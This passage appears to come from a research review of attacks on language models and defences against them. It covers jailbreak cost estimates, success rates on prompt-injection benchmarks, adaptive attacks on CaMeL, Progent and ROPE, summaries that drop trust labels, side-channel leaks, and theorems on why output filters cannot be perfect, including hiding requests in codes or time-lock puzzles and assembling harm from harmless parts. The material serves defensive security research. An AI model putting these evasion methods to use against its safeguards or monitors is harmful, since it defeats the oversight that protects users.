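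### Jailbreaks in 2026

The defences in that study were mostly research methods and small detectors, and the strongest commercial safeguards have improved since. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for four leading models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyber attacks. Its software automatically combined known techniques and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts.

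| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is about 240 times the $58 one. FAR.AI thinks developers of the weaker models could close the gap, because every weakness it found belongs to a known class that other companies already defend against. This comparison is the best recent evidence for the content framing, since the same attacks produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weak models and none against the two strong ones.

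The estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort and uses FAR.AI's software. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. In June, the UK AI Security Institute's experts had made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI says that having no universal jailbreak on its leaderboard doesn't certify a model as secure. Automated testing has since found universal jailbreaks against strong safeguards. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks found on small open models that also worked on frontier systems.

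Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often single attempts work, including attempts that unlock only one answer. For the models released in mid-November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%.

In Gray Swan's contest that month, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 contestants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up early, but skill clearly matters a lot, so an average over all attackers understates what a skilled one can do.

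Weak safeguards can look strong when tested only with direct requests. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the Chinese model gave harmful help in response to only 0.3% of direct requests. With one reusable attack, the rate rose to as much as 99.4%.

Anthropic has responded to the remaining risk partly by blocking more. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but says the company temporarily widened its safety margin while it works to reduce false positives.

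### Injections in 2026

Fable 5.1 scored very well on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, without any protection designed specifically for injections. Attacks on it succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

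Anthropic doesn't rely on this benchmark alone. It cites Nasr and colleagues on the danger of fixed tests and also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Shade made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without its injection probes, which scan what a tool returns before the model acts on it. These are the results for models with reasoning switched on:

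| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

A single attempt on Fable 5.1 succeeded about 90 times as often in this test as on the fixed benchmark. The scenarios differed, but the gap is in the direction Nasr and colleagues would predict. Sonnet 5, a smaller and cheaper model, resisted attacks far better than Fable 5.1, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more secure.

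Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios that it later attacked, an advantage that real attackers usually lack. But Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so it had little opportunity to adapt to Fable 5.1. An attacker trained against the current model would presumably do better.

In OpenAI's recent figures, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct injections and 97.13% for resisting indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The lower score is more relevant to agents because they encounter indirect injections in the emails and web pages they read.

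Some tests find no successful attacks. The Decoder reports that injections failed against Opus 5 in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. Willison (2026) discusses a challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*, which is 2.3% for 129 attempts and 0.05% for 6,000. This limit applies only to attackers like those in the test. Willison says training has made injection much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent if an injection could do irreversible damage, because somebody with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

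### What a hundred attempts reveal

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded less often within ten and a hundred attempts than they would have if every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success. Narisetty and colleagues say the figures come from Shade's coding tests, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks. Whichever source is right, the figures are consistent with some targets being much harder to attack than others. For example, attacks might always fail on 37% of the targets, while each attempt on the other 63% succeeds with probability 0.047/0.63, or about 7.5%.

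| Attempts | Measured | Predicted if all targets are equally weak | Predicted if 37% never give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The last column uses the measured rates at one and a hundred attempts, so only its prediction for ten attempts tests the idea. That prediction is close to the measured rate, though other mixtures of weak and strong targets might fit too.

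To stop a persistent attacker, a developer has to make more of the targets resist altogether. Halving the success rate of each attempt on the weak targets would look like great progress, since the rate for a single attempt would fall from 4.7% to about 2.4%. But the rate for a hundred attempts would fall only from 63.0% to 61.6%.

Opus 4.6 shows a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, ten would have been enough to reach 86%. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so how easily the model is fooled can depend heavily on the setting.

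Narisetty and colleagues conclude that a defence of this kind reduces incidents but doesn't put a limit on them. The levelling-off shows that repetition alone doesn't always succeed, but it doesn't refute their conclusion, because it has two possible explanations. Some targets may really be hard to attack, perhaps because the injected request is so unlike the user's task that the model always notices it. Or the attacker may have run out of ideas and be trying variations of a failed technique, in which case a new one could succeed against many of the remaining targets at once.

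### Do layers multiply?

Companies often combine several defences in the hope that an attack that gets past one will be stopped by the next. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. But if both miss the same attacks, they still miss 10%. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses),

and the last term can be much larger than the second detector's usual error rate.

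Anthropic's figures suggest that adding a single layer helps a lot. On Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded without probes and 2.05% with them, so about 22% of the successes remained. For Opus 5, about 15% remained. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced the success rate in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%, which leaves about 30%.

Safeguards help less against a persistent attacker. With probes, Shade still breached 58% of the Fable 5.1 scenarios that it had breached without them, because it needed only one success in 200 attempts. In the test of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the breach rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so nearly three-quarters of the breaches remained.

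Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. Three of the four filters they tested were small models of the same type, trained on similar mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks, so those three probably miss many of the same attacks.

Layers that examine different things should do better. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the default mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both "independently" because the probes examine incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. An attack does have to get past both, but that doesn't make their mistakes statistically independent. Both might miss an injection that asks for an ordinary-looking step, such as deleting a temporary file. Anthropic could check by comparing the classifier's miss rate on attacks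 that got past the probes with its miss rate on all attacks.

### Cost as a measure of security

Defenders can reply that no defense is unbreakable and that making attacks harder still improves security. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic adds that real attackers don't know exactly which system they are attacking and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught.

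The possibility of getting caught can make a big difference. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the operator notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If *p* is 2% and the operator never notices the failed attempts, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If the operator notices one failed attempt in ten, the attacker's chance of success falls to 17%, and if it notices half of them, to 4%. A mediocre detector with good monitoring may therefore protect better than a stronger detector without monitoring.

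This works best for jailbreaks of a hosted model, where one company sees every attempt from an account, though an attacker can open several accounts. It doesn't work for an open model running on the attacker's own computer. Injections fall in between. An attacker can send one email to each of a thousand people, so no single victim sees repeated attempts, but the company that runs their assistants might notice the pattern. It would have to notice quickly, because Anthropic points out that an email that works can compromise every agent that summarises it.

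The cost of finding an attack also matters less if people can share the attack. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find costs $14 per person if a thousand people use it. An attacker who can't afford to break Fable 5 can break Grok 4.5 for $58 instead, unless the task needs an ability that only Fable 5 has. FAR.AI therefore argues that the security of frontier AI as a whole depends heavily on its weakest models.

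One kind of experiment could largely settle whether these defences only delay a determined attacker. Independent testers would train an attacker against a current model with all its layers of defence running, tell it how each layer works, and let the operator ban any account it catches. Human experts would also take part. The testers would hold the false positive rate fixed, raise the attackers' budget tenfold at a time, and record the share of targets breached at each stage. If that share levelled off at a low figure, even with new attackers and new techniques, it would show that some targets are hard to breach. If it kept rising with the budget, the layers would only be delaying attackers, and their value would depend on whether an attack costs more than the attacker stands to gain.

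## How architectural defences fare, and what they leave open

A test can show only that the attackers who took part failed. A design that limits a system's actions can also be backed by a mathematical proof, which covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and many real products don't.

### Noninterference and relative security

The traditional standard for keeping secrets is noninterference: whatever an outsider sends to a system, nothing the outsider gets back depends on the secrets inside. Write *O*(*s*, *a*) for what an attacker observes when the user's secrets are *s* and the attacker sends *a*. Noninterference means that

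*O*(*s*₁, *a*) = *O*(*s*₂, *a*)

for every message *a* and every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂.

Hardly any useful assistant satisfies noninterference. Suppose a user wants an assistant to answer meeting requests with the times the user is free. The answers depend on a private calendar, so noninterference forbids them even when nobody is attacking. The developer could list permitted disclosures, but each task would need its own list.

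Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes a standard that needs no list. It compares the agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but uses a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is already a leak of the reference agent. In a simplified notation, if some message *a* gives

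*O*_agent(*s*₁, *a*) ≠ *O*_agent(*s*₂, *a*),

then some message *a*′, which may be a different one, must give

*O*_reference(*s*₁, *a*′) ≠ *O*_reference(*s*₂, *a*′).

The meeting assistant passes because, although an injection might make it reveal the calendar, the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. It fails if it also holds a password reset code and an injection can make it send that code, because the reference agent never sends the code to anyone.

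Dongol points out a gap in this definition. Suppose the task itself lets an outsider guess a PIN and learn only whether the guess is right. For any two PINs, some guess tells them apart. Under the definition, an injection that makes the agent send the whole PIN therefore adds no leak, although the attacker learns far more from it than from a single guess. A stricter version fixes the reference agent's input without regard to the secret, and the agent fails it.

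### Where the fence has to go

One of Dongol's examples closely resembles the inbox assistant. The agent looks up the user's account number, reads an email and shows a summary. It can also fetch web pages, although this task never requires it. If an injection makes the agent send the account number in a web request, it leaks something the reference agent doesn't.

The repair is to have the monitor disable the tool for fetching pages as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still follow the email's instructions and try to fetch a page, but the monitor blocks the attempt, and the user gets the summary as before.

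The fence has to come early enough. Dongol compares three agents that lose their tool for sending messages at different points.

| Design | Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the email, read a secret, remove the tool | Can leak the secret |
| Middle fence | Read the email, remove the tool, read a secret | Can leak private data already in memory |
| Early fence | Remove the tool before reading the email | Adds no leak |

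The middle design may be unsafe even though the agent reads the email before it reads the new secret. The agent may still hold private data from an earlier session, and the model can follow instructions in the email before the restrictions take effect.

A defence that blocks an agent from sending messages as soon as it has read an email also stops it from replying to that email. The system can ask the user to approve the reply, but the protection then depends on what the approval covers. Suppose the user approves a reply and the monitor allows the next message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction can make the agent send private data first, which uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply the user wanted.

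If the approval covers only the exact reply, an injected message gets through only when it is identical to the one the user approved. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing extra, but one who can also time them might learn whether the private data matches the reply, because a matching reply goes out one step early. Such a match would be very rare for an account number.

### The fence theorem

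Dongol generalises the first example into a theorem. Let *R* be the set of tools that the monitor removes when the agent first reads untrusted text. If *R* contains every tool that an injected instruction could call, and nothing later restores those tools, the agent is relatively secure. This holds whatever the plan and however susceptible the model is to injection. Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, verified the result.

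Before the agent reads anything untrusted, it has no injection to follow. Afterwards, the monitor refuses every injected call, and the attacker can't see the refusals. The attacker therefore sees the same messages the reference agent would send.

The theorem covers an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. It compares only runs that send the same number of messages between consecutive untrusted reads, so it doesn't rule out leaks through the number of messages. It also assumes that each injection causes a single call, and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers. For an agent that runs indefinitely, it further assumes that the model eventually stops following injections and returns to the plan.

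The surrounding software has to meet seven conditions:

- A trusted program runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change a step.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor.
- Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker can't observe the agent's internal steps, so showing the user a reply must not load an image from the attacker's site.
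- A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text.
- The attacker can't write to any source that the system trusts, which rules out a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders.

Many current agents fall outside the theorem. It applies only when the plan exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it doesn't cover the usual loop in which the model chooses each tool call after seeing the previous result. It also excludes search engines and other tools whose answers depend on the query, groups of agents that delegate work to each other, and harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as deleting a file.

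Relative security doesn't measure usefulness either. A monitor that refuses every call still satisfies it, because the reference agent loses the same tools. An agent that handles one email after another needs its tools back each time. Dongol shows that restoring them in the same session causes a leak, because the old email is still in the model's context. The agent therefore has to start a new session for each email.

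### An independent rerun of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues object that the designers of CaMeL, FIDES and Progent tested them mostly against fixed attacks, the same kind of test that had made detectors look strong. They therefore reran Progent on part of AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and wrote an adaptive attack against the model that writes Progent's rules.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
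|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the fixed attack. The result against the adaptive attack is weak evidence, mainly because that attack may have been poor. On Slack, it did worse than the fixed attack, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one template and didn't test an attack that used only actions Progent already allowed. The office tasks don't measure Progent's effect, because the small model ignored those injections even without a defence.

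The sample is also small. The banking test paired eight user tasks with nine injected goals, so three runs make 216 cases, and the rise from 1.9% to 3.7% is about four extra successes. Results barely varied between runs, but each run repeated the same attacks on the same tasks.

Task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The same small model wrote the rules, so the drop in completion might have been smaller with a stronger one.

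### A stronger adaptive test

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, provide better evidence. Their automated attacker revises an injection over six rounds, learning after each round only how often it succeeded. They ran it against ten defences and five main models on 389 AgentDojo cases. These are some of the results for two OpenAI models:

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed without attacks | GPT-4o-mini: adaptive attack success | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed without attacks | GPT-5.4-mini: adaptive attack success |
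|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard (a detector) | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |

Across the five models, the adaptive attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 7.7% of the time against Progent and between 0% and 1.8% against CaMeL. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but more than a quarter of the adaptive ones got through. Against CaMeL, adaptive attacks succeeded barely more often than fixed ones.

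The attacker wasn't told which defence it faced, and a determined person would make more than six revisions. To save money, Ma and colleagues also developed the attacks on Progent against a different rule-writing model from the one in the final test, so the figures are lower bounds. But the attacker had similar handicaps against the detectors and still did much better against several of them, which supports the claim that limits on actions are harder to get past than detectors.

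Attacks got past detectors most often when the agent had to work out what to do from outside text, for example because the user asked it to do everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, 54.2% of attacks succeeded on such tasks, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Progent mostly avoided this pattern, though with one model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it let through 5 of the 24 attacks on these tasks. That sample is too small to establish how Progent handles such tasks.

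CaMeL reduced task completion far more in Ma and colleagues' test than in its designers' own. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, completion fell from 89.5% to 38.6%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the designers used a stronger reasoning model and Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office tasks. Still, the results suggest that the size of the drop depends heavily on the model that writes CaMeL's programs.

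### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task requires the agent to change its plan along the way and includes outside text with at least one helpful instruction, such as a request to log in before checking out. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

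CaMeL let no attack through, but it completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Progent completed between 3.3% and 25%, while the same models without a defence completed between 10% and 60%. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced completion from 53.3% to 6.7%. It had trouble choosing permissions from more than 30 tools, and over a long task its mistakes added up until it had blocked nearly everything useful.

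AgentDyn used fixed attacks, which it acknowledges were weak against the latest models, so it mainly measures usefulness. Its tasks are also deliberately hard to complete with a fixed plan. By its count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, and real work presumably lies somewhere between the two benchmarks. AgentDyn also told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removes the approvals that CaMeL depends on. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because doing so would have required extensive new policies.

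ROPE blocks a tool call when a sensitive value in it came from untrusted text and not from the user. With GPT-4o-mini, an agent using ROPE completed 43.3% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent, and 2.9% of adaptive attacks against it succeeded. Some of the researchers who ran this test also designed ROPE, so somebody else should repeat it. If the result holds, an agent can work on open-ended tasks under strict limits and keep most of its usefulness.

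Coding agents may be harder to protect. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that do everything through one tool, which runs any command on a computer. Restricting which tools these agents may use does little, because they can read a file and send it to a stranger with the same tool. A monitor would have to judge each command instead. Extra safety instructions in the prompt reduced average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, but the drop in completed tasks varied between models.

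Defences can also slow the agent down. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks where the agent has to act on what it finds, and none combined strong protection, high usefulness and low delay. Some of those that limit the agent's actions made it up to three times as expensive to run.

### Wrong labels at the source

However well the software enforces its policy, the policy depends on labels, and the labels can be wrong. If a user pastes a stranger's message into the chat, most designs treat it as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed did not fully specify how to assign labels, such as which header or which passage of a document to trust.

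A model can't reliably work out the missing label by reading the text. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a limit on this. Suppose a system decides from text alone whether to allow a payment to the account named in a document. Let *p*_L be the probability that it allows the payment when the document is legitimate, and *p*_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. Then

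*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A),

where the right-hand side is the total variation distance between legitimate and forged texts. This is 0 if the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker can imitate a landlord's notice perfectly, the system must accept the forgery exactly as often as the real notice.

The label therefore has to come from outside the text. Software can assign it by the channel the text arrived through and treat anything unlabelled as untrusted, so a forgotten label blocks a task instead of letting an attack through. Fei and colleagues also suggest signing tool outputs so the system can check who issued a document.

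### Policies written by a model, and summaries that lose the labels

Progent enforces its rules exactly, but a language model writes them. In a test by Fei and colleagues, the agent read a notice that contained an attacker's account number, and in 8 of 80 sessions Progent's update step then added permission to pay that account. Progent's designers propose having a user approve any update that widens the agent's permissions. This would block the added permission if the user notices the wrong account.

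Long sessions make the problem worse. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and every time the software inserted the summary as a user message. The summary mixes the user's words with text from documents, so a system that takes its permissions from the latest user message treats all of it as the user's request.

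In a test of this effect, a user gave the agent their landlord's account number and asked about a notice that named a different account. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent's rules allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote them from the summary, and in 59% when GPT-5.5 did. The rules never allowed it when either model worked from the user's own words. In a further test, an agent working under the rules from the summary completed the wrong payment in 33 of 80 sessions.

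Progent's own software writes its rules once per session, so a later summary can't change them when a new request starts. Fei and colleagues had it write new rules for each request because the original method made a second task hard to do. In sessions with two requests, agents completed the second in 7 of 60 cases under the first request's rules and in 41 of 60 under new ones. CaMeL fared better after compaction, although attacks still succeeded in 3 of 36 banking sessions.

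Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent the summary but showing the model that writes the rules only what the user wrote. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. After compaction, it checks that the list of messages is complete, unaltered and in order, and blocks all actions if any check fails. In 40 test sessions without this gate, 7 attacks succeeded. With it, none succeeded while the agent worked from the summary, and the agent completed 13 tasks instead of 9.

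Nobody has yet built the gate into a finished product, but OpenAI has made a related change. Since October 2026, the model that reviews Codex's actions has treated summaries as the assistant's words. When Fei and colleagues tampered with saved summaries, the earlier version of this model approved 5 of 33 harmful calls and the later version approved none.

### Side channels

A side channel reveals a secret through something other than a message's content, such as whether or when the message is sent. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels in their own system.

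Dongol gives an example of an implicit flow that gets past labels like CaMeL's. A plan queries the quarantined model and sends an outsider 1 or 0 depending on the output. Both numbers are public, so they pass the label check. But if the quarantined model also has access to the user's private notes, an injection can make its output depend on them, and the outsider learns something about the notes.

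CaMeL has a strict mode designed to track such flows, but Dongol leaves analysing it to future work. Stricter labels would probably also block more legitimate work. In another of Dongol's examples, ordinary labels prevent a leak only because the monitor also blocks the reply the user wanted.

These leaks can be slow. An eight-digit account number contains about 27 bits (log₂ 10⁸), so if each message reveals one bit, the attacker needs at least 27 messages. Limiting the number of messages would help in that case, but it wouldn't protect a secret with only two possible values, such as whether the user has a certain illness.

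### Tired approvers

Many of these designs ultimately rely on approval from the user, who may be tired or deceived. Narisetty and colleagues discuss both risks but don't measure them. Their rerun of Progent and the tests by Ma and colleagues were automated, and AgentDyn told agents not to ask the user. We therefore know little about how much protection user approval adds.

If 5% of attacks reach an approval request and the user wrongly approves one in five of those requests, 1% of attacks succeed. The design controls how many attacks reach the user, but the rate of wrong approvals depends on the user and probably rises with the number of requests. Designers can ask for approval less often and make each request easier to judge by showing the exact recipient and message.

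Checking only an agent's final answer can miss most data leaks. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran 480 tests on an agent with a small open model. Attacks made it send out private data about 89% of the time, and checks on the visible answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Network controls, such as a list of permitted sites, worked considerably better than defences in the prompt.

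### False answers without forbidden actions

An attacker may only need the assistant to give a false answer. If a planted document makes an assistant misreport a supplier's safety record, the user may sign a contract relying on that report. The assistant has only read a file and written a summary, as the user asked. This kind of harm is explicitly outside CaMeL's scope, and relative security doesn't cover it because the attacker learns nothing.

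Designers can limit the damage by restricting what an untrusted document may supply. FIDES does this with yes-or-no answers, though an answer may still be wrong. The system can also show users which document a claim came from, so they can check the claim or look for a second source.

The same difficulty also arises with actions, such as when a user asks an agent to pay whatever account a bill names. CaMeL or ROPE can stop the payment, as CaMeL would stop the email to the letting agency, but someone then has to check whether the bill is real.

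### Testing the whole system

Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol for testing these designs. The attacker would know the policy and could revise injections automatically, exploit labels that outsiders can influence, deceive the person who approves actions, and look for side channels. Testers would report how often forbidden actions succeeded, how much useful work the agent completed, how often it asked for approval, and how much time and computing the defence added.

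The results described here suggest several additions. The people who label the data shouldn't know where the attacks will appear. The tasks should include both routine jobs and open-ended ones like AgentDyn's, in the proportions found in real use. Sessions should run long enough to trigger compaction. Ordinary employees should approve requests during a normal day's work. Some attackers should try to do harm using only actions the policy allows.

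Testers would also need to record how each attack succeeded. If attackers with much larger budgets still couldn't cause a forbidden action, and the agent remained nearly as useful as an undefended one, that would largely settle the dispute over actions in favour of the security framing. If most successful attacks relied on wrong labels or careless approvals, better enforcement software wouldn't help much, and developers would need to improve labelling and approvals instead. If the attacks failed but the agent also failed at open-ended work, these designs would suit jobs like invoice processing but not the general assistants many companies want to sell.

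## When the text itself is the harm

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to purify a nerve agent, and the chatbot explains. The user hasn't stolen anyone's permissions, so designs such as CaMeL and Progent have nothing to block.

The security framing fits least well when the text itself is the harm. Even so, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) concluded in *LLM Censorship* that preventing such harm is a computer security problem. They argue that no filter can reliably judge what a model's output means, so developers should borrow security methods such as access control and user monitoring.

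### Why no filter can judge every program

Their argument starts with a filter that must block every computer program that would erase a user's files and allow every program that wouldn't. Someone could write a program that does a calculation and erases the files only if the calculation ends. To classify it, the filter would have to determine whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

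These proofs assume unlimited memory, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge real systems don't have. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show that if a model could produce every finite text, a filter that makes no mistakes exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. When no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

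A model that stops at a length limit can produce only finitely many texts, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would, in principle, be a perfect filter. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens allow about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Amer and colleagues also show that, for a policy no algorithm can decide, no single method produces the right filter for every length limit.

Infinitely many mistakes can still be extremely rare in practice. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks everything forbidden while wrongly blocking less than that share of answers. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of perfect filtering but leaves open whether a classifier can reach a false positive rate of 0.05%. It is even less relevant to the nerve agent, because instructions for a chemist aren't a program. To extend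 the result to a reader, Amer and colleagues have to assume someone who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory.

Their result about monitors is more relevant to the dispute between the two framings. If the harm is a particular action, a monitor that observes every action and can stop it can prevent the harm every time, even though no filter could have predicted the action from the program's text. But when the harm is the delivery of a text, the monitor has to judge the text before delivering it, so it faces the same problem as the filter.

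### Answers that a filter can't read

Glukhov and colleagues prove another theorem that does cover texts of limited length. They assume that if a text is forbidden, so is any coded version that the recipient can decode. They also assume that the model can apply any code the user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user has. Some code turns a forbidden recipe into the sentence "The museum opens at nine". Since the user might have this code, the filter would have to block the sentence, and by the same reasoning every other text. The filter must therefore either permit every text or block every text.

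The assumption about codes strongly favors the attacker. A code that turned one short sentence into a whole recipe would have to contain the recipe, so the user would already know it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers usually don't know the answer and would need a general-purpose code. Text in such a code often looks like nonsense, and a developer could block answers that its filter can't read. The researchers also say that the theorem doesn't cover filters that consider the request and the answer together, and that they didn't study methods that use the model's internal activity. Anthropic's newer classifiers use both approaches.

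Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that use less computation than the model they protect. This is the normal arrangement, since a developer with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use that as the model instead. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a set number of steps to solve, however many computers work on them. One such puzzle is to calculate

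*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

the remainder when *n* divides that power of *r*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the solver has to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times. With *n* = 33, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder on division by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 almost at once. Setting a puzzle is therefore quick even when solving it is slow.

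Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. Each harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key, the result extends to every filter that runs in polynomial time, which includes practically any filter a company could run.

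They prove a similar result for outputs. For every model, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. Neither the model nor the filter has access to the measure of harm, which represents what happens when someone uses the output in the world.

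These theorems show that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. An ordinary chatbot doesn't search every prompt for a hidden puzzle and solve it. A malicious developer could build a model that does, so the theorems are a good reason not to trust a stranger's model just because it has a filter. They are weaker evidence against Anthropic's system. In the theorem about prompts, the harmful answer may still be in plain language, where an output classifier could catch it. Both results also concern filters that can't access the model's internals. If a model had to decode a hidden request before answering it, a probe might detect the request in the model's internal activity.

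### Harm assembled from harmless parts

A filter that checks each answer separately, and judges every one correctly, could still let a user assemble something harmful from answers the developer would give to anybody. For example, backup software and ransomware both encrypt files, so a user could ask for ordinary file-encryption code and use it as one part of ransomware. Glukhov and colleagues call this kind of attack a mosaic prompt.

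The user still has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A model that recites the alphabet has supplied every letter of every recipe, but only someone who already has the recipe can put the letters in order. Glukhov and colleagues therefore think developers have to assess the practical risk case by case.

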